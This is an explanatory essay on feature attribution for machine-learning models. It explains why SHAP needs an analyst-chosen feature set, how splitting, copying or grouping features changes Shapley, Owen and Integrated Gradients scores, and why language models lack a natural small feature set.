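# Choosing the features in model attribution: why SHAP needs a feature set and why language models lack a small one

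## What is a feature, and what does an attribution method do with it?

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. Each method takes one output, such as a probability, and a list of features, called the feature set, and gives every feature a score for its share in that output. Together, the scores are called the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, one of the most widely used methods. SHAP's scores are additive, meaning that a base value plus the scores of all the features equals the model's output. Someone has to choose the feature set before the scores can be computed, and how hard that is depends very much on the model.

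Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a credit-risk model, an ensemble of decision trees that takes 14 columns of data about a borrower, including income and debt-to-income ratio, and returns a probability of default. The columns are the obvious candidates for the features that drove a borrower's result. They already have names, and a reader can take in 14 attribution scores at a glance. American credit rules more or less assume a list of this kind. A lender that refuses an application based on a scoring system must give its reasons, and under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Comment for 1002.9*, those reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored. "Age of automobile" is an acceptable reason even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with credit. The Bureau considers more than four reasons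 unlikely to help.

We can ask the same question about the word a language model produces to continue a page of text. The page contains letters, words, sentences, names, a topic, a tone and perhaps an argument. Any of these might have driven the output, but the page doesn't list them as separate features the way a table does with its columns.

### What a language model takes in and computes

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and an embedding of about 768 numbers, which are the sizes of a small model. A page of 650 tokens therefore enters such a model as roughly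 half a million numbers. At this stage, a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, apart from an added component that marks its position.

These numbers pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at "bank" can depend on the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the numbers already at each position, and later layers work on the running total.

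The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. They differ from its weights, which training fixes and which stay the same for every input, whereas each new page produces new activations. A neuron is one coordinate of the activations in a layer. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that respond to rare tokens, uses the word in its usual narrow sense. An MLP computes

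MLP(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of numbers at one position, the W's and b's are weights, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. The neurons are the entries of the middle vector, φ(W₁x + b₁).

After the last layer, the model turns the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The next token is drawn from that distribution (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). An attribution for a language model usually divides credit for one of these probabilities or for a closely related quantity.

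### Three meanings of one word

Researchers use "feature" for three different things: a variable that the model takes as input, a part of the input that an analyst switches on and off to explain an output, and a property that the network represents internally. In the loan model, each column is both a variable and a part, so the difference is easy to miss. The two differ in the language model, whose input variables are, taken literally, the half a million numbers. A separate score for each number would give an analyst too many scores to be useful.

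Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made this distinction in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, an attribution method older than SHAP. They separated the features a classifier uses from the interpretable representation, the version of the input used to explain the classifier's output to people. A text classifier may use word embeddings while the explanation uses only the presence or absence of words. An image classifier may take three colour values for every pixel while the explanation uses super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. In their notation, the input is a vector x of d real numbers and the interpretable version is a vector x′ of d′ zeros and ones, where d and d′ can differ.

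LIME makes many variants of one input by switching some of its parts off, and runs the classifier on each variant. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the zeros and ones, giving more weight to the variants closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee kept this arrangement for SHAP, with a function that maps each pattern of zeros and ones back to an input that the model being explained can run on.

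So even in the loan table, the attribution method scores a switch. For income, "on" means this borrower's income and "off" means a substitute value, which Sarpong and Commey take from 1,000 training records. Sokol and Flach (2020) conclude in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* that the choice of representation defines the question an explanation answers. They also complain that explainer developers tend to reuse an earlier representation without asking whether it suits the case.

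The remaining meaning comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects related behaviour. The structure is often a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Other researchers use "feature" to mean a single neuron or a node in a circuit, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. "Internal feature" is the safer term for all of these.

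This last meaning is itself ambiguous. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a feature is a pattern in the input data that some layer encodes, and the direction that encodes it has a separate name. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from philosophy to separate the two. The vehicle is the thing in the network that carries the information, and the content is what the information is about. For example, a direction in activation space is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge is a content it might represent. If an attribution method gives that direction a score of 0.3, the score applies to the vehicle. Concluding that the mention of the bridge contributed 0.3 requires separate evidence that the direction represents the bridge.

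Researchers differ on how much the three meanings matter if the scoring is the same. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe one attribution function that can score input features, training examples or network components with the same few techniques. Sarpong and Commey leave the study of internals out of their survey because they treat "what does the model compute?" as a different question from "what features mattered for this prediction?" Barez and colleagues take a position in between. They say that scores on the input show which inputs matter but not how the model uses them, and that the same methods can be applied to the layers inside. Zhang and colleagues seem right about the techniques, but a formula that accepts any list of parts will return scores even for a bad list, so the list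 has to be chosen with care.

### One output, or the model in general

The loan question was about one borrower. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call an explanation of a single prediction local, and an explanation of a model's behaviour across a whole dataset global. Ribeiro and colleagues tie the difference to trust, since a doctor deciding about one patient needs to trust one prediction, while a hospital choosing software needs to trust the model as a whole. An explanation that fits the model well near one input may fit it badly elsewhere.

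One of their cases shows how a local explanation can lead to a global finding. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME gave high scores to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The reason was in the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. They could go from one post to the whole dataset because "Posting" is the same item and plays the same role in every post. This doesn't work for super-pixels, because the twelfth patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. Sokol and Flach therefore call these representations implicitly local, valid only for the input they were made from.

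For a language model, the analyst has to define even the single output being explained, which may be the next token or the whole answer. According to *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026), the meaning of a score depends on which of these the analyst wants to explain.

### What makes a feature useful

A feature is useful in an explanation to the extent that a person can understand it, it can change independently of other features, the model responds to it, and it means the same thing across inputs. A feature can have any of these properties without the others.

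Features with readable names can still confuse people. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with social workers who screened referrals for possible child abuse. The screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and the contributions of features from a plain linear model. People had chosen the model's 400-odd features by hand and described them in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the style of explanation. One feature was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Having too many features also makes a prediction hard to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues think it is unreasonable to expect anyone to follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is shown.

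Some columns in the loan table cannot change independently. If a borrower's income falls and the debts stay the same, the ratio of debt to income has to rise. A method that swaps the income but not the ratio gives the model a borrower with inconsistent figures. In Sarpong and Commey's example the two columns have a correlation of 0.71, and they warn that the standard SHAP calculation gives too little credit to their joint effect. With images, the problem is more basic. Most image models cannot accept an image with parts missing, so the analyst has to paint over a patch instead of removing it. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and covered every patch but one. The probability was still 77% when they painted each covered patch in its own average colour, but 9% when they used black. Painting in average colours had removed little of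 the information the classifier used, so an analyst could learn little about the patches from scores based on it.

Requiring that the model respond to each feature guards against lists that the reader understands but that miss the cause of the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". Listing which super-pixels, or patches of the image, are present cannot explain that label, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A model can also respond to a feature in a way that makes no sense to the reader. One of Zytek's child-welfare experts saw that missing birth dates for both parents significantly lowered the predicted risk. The expert understood the feature but could not imagine why it would protect a child. Such a score is still useful because it may expose a fault in the data.

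A feature's scores can be compared between inputs, or added up over a dataset, only if the feature means the same thing in each input. Barez and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. The column "income" meets the requirement because it means the same thing in every row of the table. The word "bank" does not, because it sometimes means a lender and sometimes the side of a river, though each of those two concepts meets it.

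These properties conflict. Engineers rescale columns, or split a category such as gender into several true-or-false variables, because models work better that way, but each such step makes the model's variables harder for a social worker to recognise. Zytek and colleagues recommend reversing these transformations before showing anyone an explanation, and for the screeners they changed "gender is male: TRUE" back to "gender: male". This is usually feasible with a table, because a person wrote the transformation and can undo it. In a language model, the transformations that matter are learned during training, and nobody has a list of them.

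The loan columns nearly have all four properties, with income and its ratio as a known exception. Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, in part because the meaningful unit might be a piece of a token, a token, a longer span or a whole document. Their table of preferred methods by field lists "N/A" for these models. An analyst can still pick a unit and compute the scores, but that leaves the question of what the scores establish when no available feature set has all four properties.

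## Why must SHAP be given a feature set before it can start?

SHAP uses a formula from cooperative game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for splitting what a group of players earns together. The formula needs a list of the players and a value function, which gives the earnings of every possible subset of them. When SHAP explains a model, the features are the players and the model's output is the earnings. The formula doesn't determine what the features are, so an analyst has to supply them, along with a way to run the model when some of them are absent.

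### From players to scores

Lundberg and Lee reuse LIME's vectors of zeros and ones. If the analyst has divided an input x into M parts, a vector z′ records which parts are present. The vector for the complete input, x′, normally contains only ones. A function h_x turns each vector back into an input the model can run on, so h_x(x′) = x. The subscript shows that the function is specific to x.

van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives an example with a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, which he cuts into four quarters. In his version, h_x(1, 1, 1, 1) is the original photograph, and h_x(0, 1, 1, 0) is the same photograph with its top-left and bottom-right quarters painted black. There are only 16 images that this h_x can produce, and the scores depend on the classifier's output for those 16 and nothing else.

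The explanation itself is a small model that adds up one number for each part that is present:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here φ₀ is the output when every part is absent, and φᵢ is the score of part i. Let v(S) stand for f(h_x(z′)), the output of the model f when only the parts in the subset S are present. The Shapley formula for the score is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

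where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The second bracket is what part i adds to the subset. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So a part's score is the average amount it adds when the parts join one at a time in random order.

Take a model that rates the sentiment of a review consisting of the phrase "not bad". Suppose it returns 0 when neither word is present, −1 for "not" alone, −3 for "bad" alone and +2 for the two together. With the words as players there are two orderings. If "not" joins first, it adds −1, and "bad" then adds 3 by taking the rating from −1 to +2. If "bad" joins first, it adds −3, and "not" then adds 5. The averages are

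- "not": (−1 + 5) / 2 = 2
- "bad": (3 − 3) / 2 = 0

If the analyst treats the phrase as one player, there is only one ordering, and "not bad" scores 2.

"Bad" gets a zero even though it strongly affects the model's rating. It lowers the rating by 3 when it stands alone and raises it by 3 when it follows "not", so the two effects cancel in the average. The combined effect of the two words differs from the sum of their separate effects, which is called an interaction. The formula has to divide this interaction between the words unless the phrase is treated as a single player.

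### Uniqueness, for a given list of players

Other rules could split the +2, but Lundberg and Lee argue that only the Shapley formula has three desirable properties. Local accuracy is the additivity of SHAP's scores, with φ₀ as the base value. Missingness means that a part absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if a part adds at least as much to every subset in model A as it does in model B, its score in A must be at least as high as in B.

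Van Batenburg shows that the theorem needs a fourth property, symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee had called redundant, because these three don't single out the Shapley values. Symmetry means that two parts get equal scores if they add the same amount to every subset. His counterexample is a rule that removes the parts in a fixed order and gives each one credit for the resulting drop. Applied to "not bad", with "not" removed first, the rule gives "not" a score of 5 and "bad" a score of −3. These scores also add up to 2, and the rule has all three of the original properties. Once he adds symmetry and applies the conditions only to parts present in the input, the Shapley values are the only solution.

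Even after the repair, the theorem requires a fixed list of parts. Lundberg and Lee say that it holds "for a given simplified input mapping", and van Batenburg's proof likewise takes that mapping, h_x, as fixed. All four properties concern the scores of parts that the analyst has already listed. Even consistency, which compares two models, compares them on the same parts. None of the properties compares one list of parts with another. They allow only the scores 2 and 0 when the two words are the players, and only the score 2 when the phrase is the single player, but they give no basis for choosing the words over the phrase.

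*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws the same conclusion about tables of data. The modeller must decide which features count as players, and the paper shows that this decision can change the scores even when one column duplicates another.

### What stands in for an absent part

Besides dividing the input into parts, h_x has to determine what the model receives in place of each absent part. The four ratings of "not bad" depended on an unstated choice of this kind. Deleting "not" leaves the review "bad", while replacing it with a filler word may produce a different rating and therefore different scores. In the loan table, deletion isn't possible if the model expects a number in every column.

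The simplest substitute is a fixed baseline, the same value every time:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_S̄)

Here x_S holds the input's own values for the parts that are present, and b_S̄ holds the baseline values for the rest. Common baselines include zeros, averages, blurred images and a paraphrase of a sentence, according to Sarpong and Commey. A fixed baseline takes little compute because each subset needs only one run of the model. But the scores explain only the difference between this input and that baseline, which may be peculiar rather than neutral, such as an applicant with an income of zero.

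The marginal value function replaces the single baseline with an average over many records from the data:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_S̄) ]

Each record supplies values for the absent columns, whatever the present columns contain. This can produce inputs that could never occur, like the borrower whose income no longer fits the debt-to-income ratio. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives the example of a table with columns for age and for holding a driving licence, where the method may combine an age under 16 with a licence. Nothing like these inputs appeared in the model's training data, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet that output goes into the scores. A dishonest developer can exploit this. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real people but behave differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP's sampling creates,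 so that the scores look fair.

A variant of the marginal method draws each absent column separately, which also breaks the links among the absent columns and makes impossible combinations more common. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) still rated this variant the clearest.

The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs by averaging only over cases that match the present values:

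v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

This is harder to compute because the analyst has to know how the absent columns depend on the present ones, separately for every subset. Few records, if any, will match an applicant's exact income and debts, so in practice the analyst has to build a second model, of the data, to explain the first.

The conditional method also gives credit to features that the model ignores. Rozenfeld works out the scores for a linear model with two correlated features. Suppose the output is the second feature, both features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. For an input where both equal 1, the marginal scores are 0 and 1, while Rozenfeld's formula gives conditional scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The first feature gets 0.4 because knowing it alone raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, even though changing it would not affect the output.

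Rozenfeld considers this a basic error because it treats a correlation as a cause, and he concludes that the marginal method is sound and has only practical problems. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They point out that an auditor may want an unused feature to get credit when the model relies on a proxy for it, as in redlining, where lenders turned people down because of their neighbourhood and so, in effect, because of their race. Rozenfeld also cites a proposal to let the purpose decide, with marginal scores for questions about the model and conditional scores for questions about the data. That seems the most sensible rule, since credit that belongs to another column is useful to someone looking for a proxy but not to someone who wants to know what the loan model does with the income column.

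Readers often have to check whether a score comes from the conditional or the marginal version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but to make it computable they assumed that the features are independent, which gives the marginal version. The two versions agree when the features are independent. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the marginal version now dominates both recent research and the most common software. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, describes the conditional version as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats the choice between them as unsettled.

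### The number of subsets

The formula needs the value of every subset of the parts, regardless of what replaces the absent ones, and M parts have 2^M subsets. The 14 columns of the loan table have 16,384 subsets. If the analyst averages over 1,000 training records for each subset, explaining the prediction for one borrower takes about 16 million runs of the model. A page of 650 tokens has 2^650 subsets, a number with 196 digits.

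For ensembles of decision trees, like the loan model, an algorithm called TreeSHAP gets around this by computing the averages directly from the trees. For models in general, Lundberg and Lee offer KernelSHAP, which turns the problem into a regression. They show that the Shapley values are also the coefficients that result from fitting the additive model g to the model's outputs by least squares, provided that a subset with s parts present has the weight

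π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty subset and the full one, which forces the fit to be exact for both. Among the rest, the smallest and largest subsets count most. With 14 columns, a subset containing a single column has 924 times the weight of a subset containing seven.

The regression also shows how much an additive explanation can miss. For "not bad", the fitted model is exact for the empty review and for the whole phrase. But it predicts +2 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone, when the true ratings are −1 and −3. Both predictions are 3 points too high because the model has no term for the interaction between the words.

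A regression is practical because it can run on a sample. KernelSHAP draws some of the subsets at random, runs the model on those and fits g to the results. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on sampling methods, explains why the estimates approach the exact values as the sample grows, and checks this on a game small enough to solve exactly. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain how a network classified an image of a handwritten digit, a tiny fraction of the possible subsets of its pixels. A common improvement is to pair each sampled subset with its complement, which contains all the other parts. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves that this gives the same estimates as adding a term to the regression for every pair of players, which explains why it helps.

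Sampling makes the scores practical to compute for a given list of parts, but sometimes the list has to change. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) could score each column when they tested SHAP on tables. For images, the individual pixels had too many subsets to approximate the scores well, so they followed the software's documentation and blocked out groups of pixels.

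### An impossibility theorem for fixed features

Even if nobody disputes the columns of the loan table, a positive score for a borrower's debt-to-income ratio doesn't, in general, support the conclusion that a lower ratio would reduce the predicted probability of default. This follows from the main result of Bilodeau and colleagues.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy and its φ₀ is the model's average output over the baseline data. It is linear in their sense if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP is both complete and linear, and so is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

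The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline data must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a simple piecewise linear shape outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

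A user who sees only the scores can't tell apart any two ways the model might behave near the input, such as an output that rises with the feature and one that falls, with a better guarantee than random guessing provides. In a hypothesis test between rising and falling, the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model plus the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one can't exceed 1, a total that a coin flip already achieves.

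For a model with a single feature, the SHAP score is the output at the feature's present value minus the average output over the baseline data. Changing the model far from the present value can move that average, and therefore the score, to any number without changing the model's behaviour near the present value. So two models that behave identically near the present value can have very different scores, and a rising model can have the same score as a falling one.

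The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is simple. In a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's score is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight. But the score can be misleading even for models that aren't very complicated. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a family of one-variable polynomials that is too simple to meet the second condition. When they draw the polynomial's coefficient at random, the score has the opposite sign to the true slope more than a quarter of the time.

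A guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but the networks people train might behave better than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores could predict which way the output changed, or whether it changed much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. These results are stronger evidence about ordinary use than the theorem is, because nobody designed the networks to produce misleading scores.

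Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result with a different argument in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. SHAP provides one equation per feature, but the unknowns are the average outputs for the different subsets, so the loan table gives 14 equations with 16,383 unknowns. They call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity is measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this definition, SHAP scores are informative about decision trees with a known depth limit, but not about trees of unlimited depth, even when those trees are combined in a way that rules out interactions.

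*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever provides SHAP scores should also report how stable the scores are and state which conclusions a reader may draw from them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the user first define the end task, meaning the exact question the explanation has to answer, and then look for a method that answers it directly, which may just mean running the model many times.

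One example is an X-ray classifier that may be reacting to a ten-pixel watermark. The user varies those pixels at random and checks whether the output changes. Given a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so this test isn't a general replacement for attribution. But the user doesn't have to choose a feature set for the whole image, because the test only concerns the watermark's pixels.

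The theorem as stated doesn't cover features with only two values, such as a word that is either present or absent, but the advice still applies. To see what rating the review would get without "not", an analyst can run the model on "bad". The rating drops 5 points, from +2 to −3, while the SHAP score of "not" is 2.

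## How do the scores change when the same input is divided differently?

Suppose a model returns 6 when its input contains both A and B, and 0 otherwise. If A and B are the players, whichever joins second adds the whole 6. Each joins second in half of the orderings, so each scores 3.

If we split B into two pieces, B₁ and B₂, and the model needs both, the output appears only when all three players are present. Each player joins last in a third of the orderings, so each scores 2. B's total rises from 3 to 4, although the model and the input are the same.

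Duplicating a feature has the opposite effect. Let C be an exact duplicate of B, so that A produces the 6 with either one. A then adds 6 unless it joins before both B and C, which happens in a third of the orderings, so A scores 4. B adds 6 only in the order A, B, C, which is one of the six orderings, so B scores 1, as does C.

| Players | Score of A | Scores of B and its pieces or copies | Total for B |
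|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, B₁, B₂ (the model needs both pieces) | 2 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| A, B, C (either copy is enough) | 4 | 1 and 1 | 2 |

An analyst could report that A and B matter equally, that B matters twice as much as A, or that A matters twice as much as B. The gap widens as B is divided into more pieces or as more copies of it are included. B's scores add up to 5.4 if it consists of nine necessary pieces, and to 0.6 if there are nine interchangeable copies of it.

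The numbers for the copy follow from equations in Kumar and colleagues, who use the conditional value function. If two columns always hold the same value, knowing one is as good as knowing both. So v(B), v(C) and v(B, C) are equal, and so are v(A, B), v(A, C) and v(A, B, C). The Shapley formula then shrinks to

φ_A = ⅓ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ⅔ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

φ_B = φ_C = ⅓ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ⅙ [v(A, B) − v(A)]

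With v(A, B) = 6 and every smaller value at 0, this gives A a score of 4 and B and C scores of 1 each. If the analyst leaves C off the list, all the fractions become ½ and A and B go back to 3 each. Kumar and colleagues point out that this affects fairness audits. If B is a protected characteristic and C is a harmless-looking column that matches it perfectly, two auditors of the same model will report different scores for B if only one of them counts C as a player.

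The marginal value function doesn't remove the problem, because it can replace one copy of a column while keeping the other, even though the two never differ in the data. If absent columns are set to zero, a model that reads only A and B gives scores of 3, 3 and 0 to A, B and the copy of B. A model that accepts either copy gives 4, 1 and 1, and one that requires both gives 2, 2 and 2. All three models return the same output for every real record, so an analyst couldn't tell from the data which scores to expect.

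### Equal shares of each interaction

There is another way to write the Shapley value that makes these changes easy to predict. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a sum of separate contributions m(T), one for each set of players T. For a single player, m is what that player adds alone. For a larger set, it is the interaction, meaning what remains of v(T) after subtracting the contributions of all the smaller sets inside T. Game theorists call these numbers Harsanyi dividends. A player's Shapley value is

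φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|

where the sum runs over every set T that includes player i. In words, the formula divides each interaction equally among its members.

In the review "not bad", "not" alone contributes −1 and "bad" alone contributes −3. The phrase has a rating of +2, so the interaction is 2 + 1 + 3 = 6. Each word gets half of the interaction, so "not" scores −1 + 3 = 2 and "bad" scores −3 + 3 = 0, the same as before.

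When we cut B in two, the interaction of 6 was shared equally among three players instead of two, so B's pieces together got 4. When we instead add C, a copy of B, A has an interaction of 6 with B and another of 6 with C. All three together still produce only 6, so their three-way interaction must be −6. Each interaction is split equally among its players, so A gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4, and B and C each get 3 − 2 = 1.

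Equal shares are a consequence of the symmetry property, which has no way of recognising that two of the players used to be one.

### When a merged group scores the sum of its members

*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2018) compares the score of a group treated as one player with the sum of its members' separate scores. Suppose the output is 1 when all n players are present and 0 otherwise. Then c of the players score c/n in total when they are separate, but 1/(n − c + 1) when they are merged. With ten players, merging five of them lowers their combined score from 1/2 to 1/6.

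Merging a group of players leaves their total unchanged if every interaction either stays inside the group or involves at most one of its members. For example, "not bad" can be a single player in a longer review without changing its total if the phrase doesn't interact with the other words. If an interaction involves several members of the group and at least one player outside it, merging reduces the group's share of it. This lowers the group's total when the interaction is positive, as with the two pieces of B, whose total drops from 4 to 3, and raises it when the interaction is negative, as with the two copies, whose total rises from 2 to 3. The total can also stay the same when the condition isn't met, because these gains and losses can cancel.

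Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the same idea to prediction models, with the whole feature set sorted into groups and each group acting as one player. They prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores under two conditions:

- The model is a sum of functions, each of which uses the features of one group only.
- The groups are statistically independent of each other.

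The second condition is needed because they use the conditional value function, under which correlation creates interactions even in an additive model. In the linear example with a correlation of 0.8, the two features had an interaction of −0.8 even though the model ignored one of them. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues found that the two ways of scoring a group differed more as the correlation between groups rose. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not make the scores differ, as expected, because each product involves only one member of each group.

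They say real data rarely meet these conditions, so an analyst who adds up the SHAP scores of related columns should not expect the same answer as one who groups the columns first.

### Group values, hierarchies and causal orderings

Even so, Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping features before computing the scores. This reduces the number of terms in the formula from 2^(M−1) for M features to 2^(G−1) for G groups, so sorting 50 features into five groups cuts the number by a factor of more than 10 trillion. It also gives the reader fewer scores. In their main example, a random forest predicts car insurance claims from 23 features, grouped into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a driver with ten penalty points and a recently revoked licence, the track record raised the predicted risk significantly.

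But a group's score doesn't show how much each feature in the group contributed. One policyholder is a single mother of four who commutes 27 miles and has two children who drive. Her personal information raised her predicted risk, but the score doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features by meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other, but they admit that there is no gold standard and that it may help to compute scores for several groupings.

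They also see no reason to prefer the sum of the members' scores, because the sum is generally not a Shapley value for the game between groups. This seems too strong, since Flores and colleagues show that four properties determine the merged score and that changing one of them gives the sum instead. That property sets the share a group of c players gets when the output requires all n players. The merged score gives the group one share out of n − c + 1, and the sum gives it c shares out of n. Two columns that record the same debt should probably count as one player, but there is a case for counting income and years of employment as two, because they are different facts about a borrower.

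The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, scores both the groups and their members. It averages each member's contribution only over orderings in which the members of each group join one directly after another. This divides the output among the groups by the Shapley formula, then divides each group's score among its members. With A in one group and the two pieces of B in another, A scores 3 and each piece scores 1.5. If B is copied instead of cut, A still scores 3, and B and its copy score 1.5 each. B's total stays 3 however it is cut or copied, as long as all its pieces and copies are in the same group.

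The Owen value requires someone to supply the groups, or a hierarchy of them if the groups contain smaller groups. If A and B₁ are grouped and B₂ is left alone, the scores for A, B₁ and B₂ become 1.5, 1.5 and 3, which raises B's total to 4.5. Dividing the contents of a group differently doesn't change the group's total, but the Owen value, like SHAP, doesn't determine which grouping is right.

Causal knowledge can also limit the orderings. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and others to count only the orderings in which causes join before their effects. If C merely records what B caused, then B always joins before C, and C scores zero. According to Kumar and colleagues, A and B then get the same scores as they would without C, but this is true only if C must also join after A, which gives A, B and C scores of 3, 3 and 0. If the only rule is that B joins before C, three orderings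 remain, and the scores are 4, 2 and 0.

This method gives up symmetry and needs causal facts that can't be obtained from the model. These facts are easy to find for a debt-to-income ratio, which is calculated from the other columns, but harder to find for most pairs of features. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' sensitivity to the analyst's knowledge of causes a significant limitation.

### Integrated Gradients and grouping

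Integrated Gradients avoids part of the problem because it doesn't switch players on one at a time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input variable i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

where F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, all the variables move together in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The gradient at each point shows how much of the change in output is due to variable i. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), and in practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations are usually enough.

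In a language model, Integrated Gradients gives a score to each number in the embeddings. A token's score is the sum over its numbers, and a word's score is the sum over its tokens. An analyst can add up SHAP scores in the same way, but running SHAP again with the word as one player may give a different total. With Integrated Gradients the two calculations always agree, because the numbers move together along the path whether or not the analyst groups them.

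Economists have long known the same method as Aumann–Shapley pricing, a way to share the cost of a joint project. It treats every unit of every good as a separate player, so a customer who orders ten units counts as ten players, whether the order is placed under one name or several. *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (Sprumont, 2004) shows that, for goods in indivisible units, this is the only method that satisfies a set of three properties, one of which is that customers never gain by merging or splitting their orders.

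However, this keeps the totals fixed only when the analyst regroups variables that the model already has. If the analyst describes the input with different variables, the scores can still change. If the output is 6ab, where a and b each go from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each of them 3. If the model instead takes two variables, b₁ and b₂, whose product is b, the output is 6ab₁b₂, each variable scores 2, and B's total is 4 again. If b is the sum of two variables, B's total stays at 3. The totals differ because b takes different intermediate values between the baseline and the input when it is a product than when it is a sum, even though the end points are the same.

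Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable variables alike, but the proof still assumes a list of variables. They also show that Integrated Gradients can disagree sharply with the Shapley value. If a function returns the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because that input is the smaller one along the entire path from the baseline. The Shapley value gives each input half. They consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

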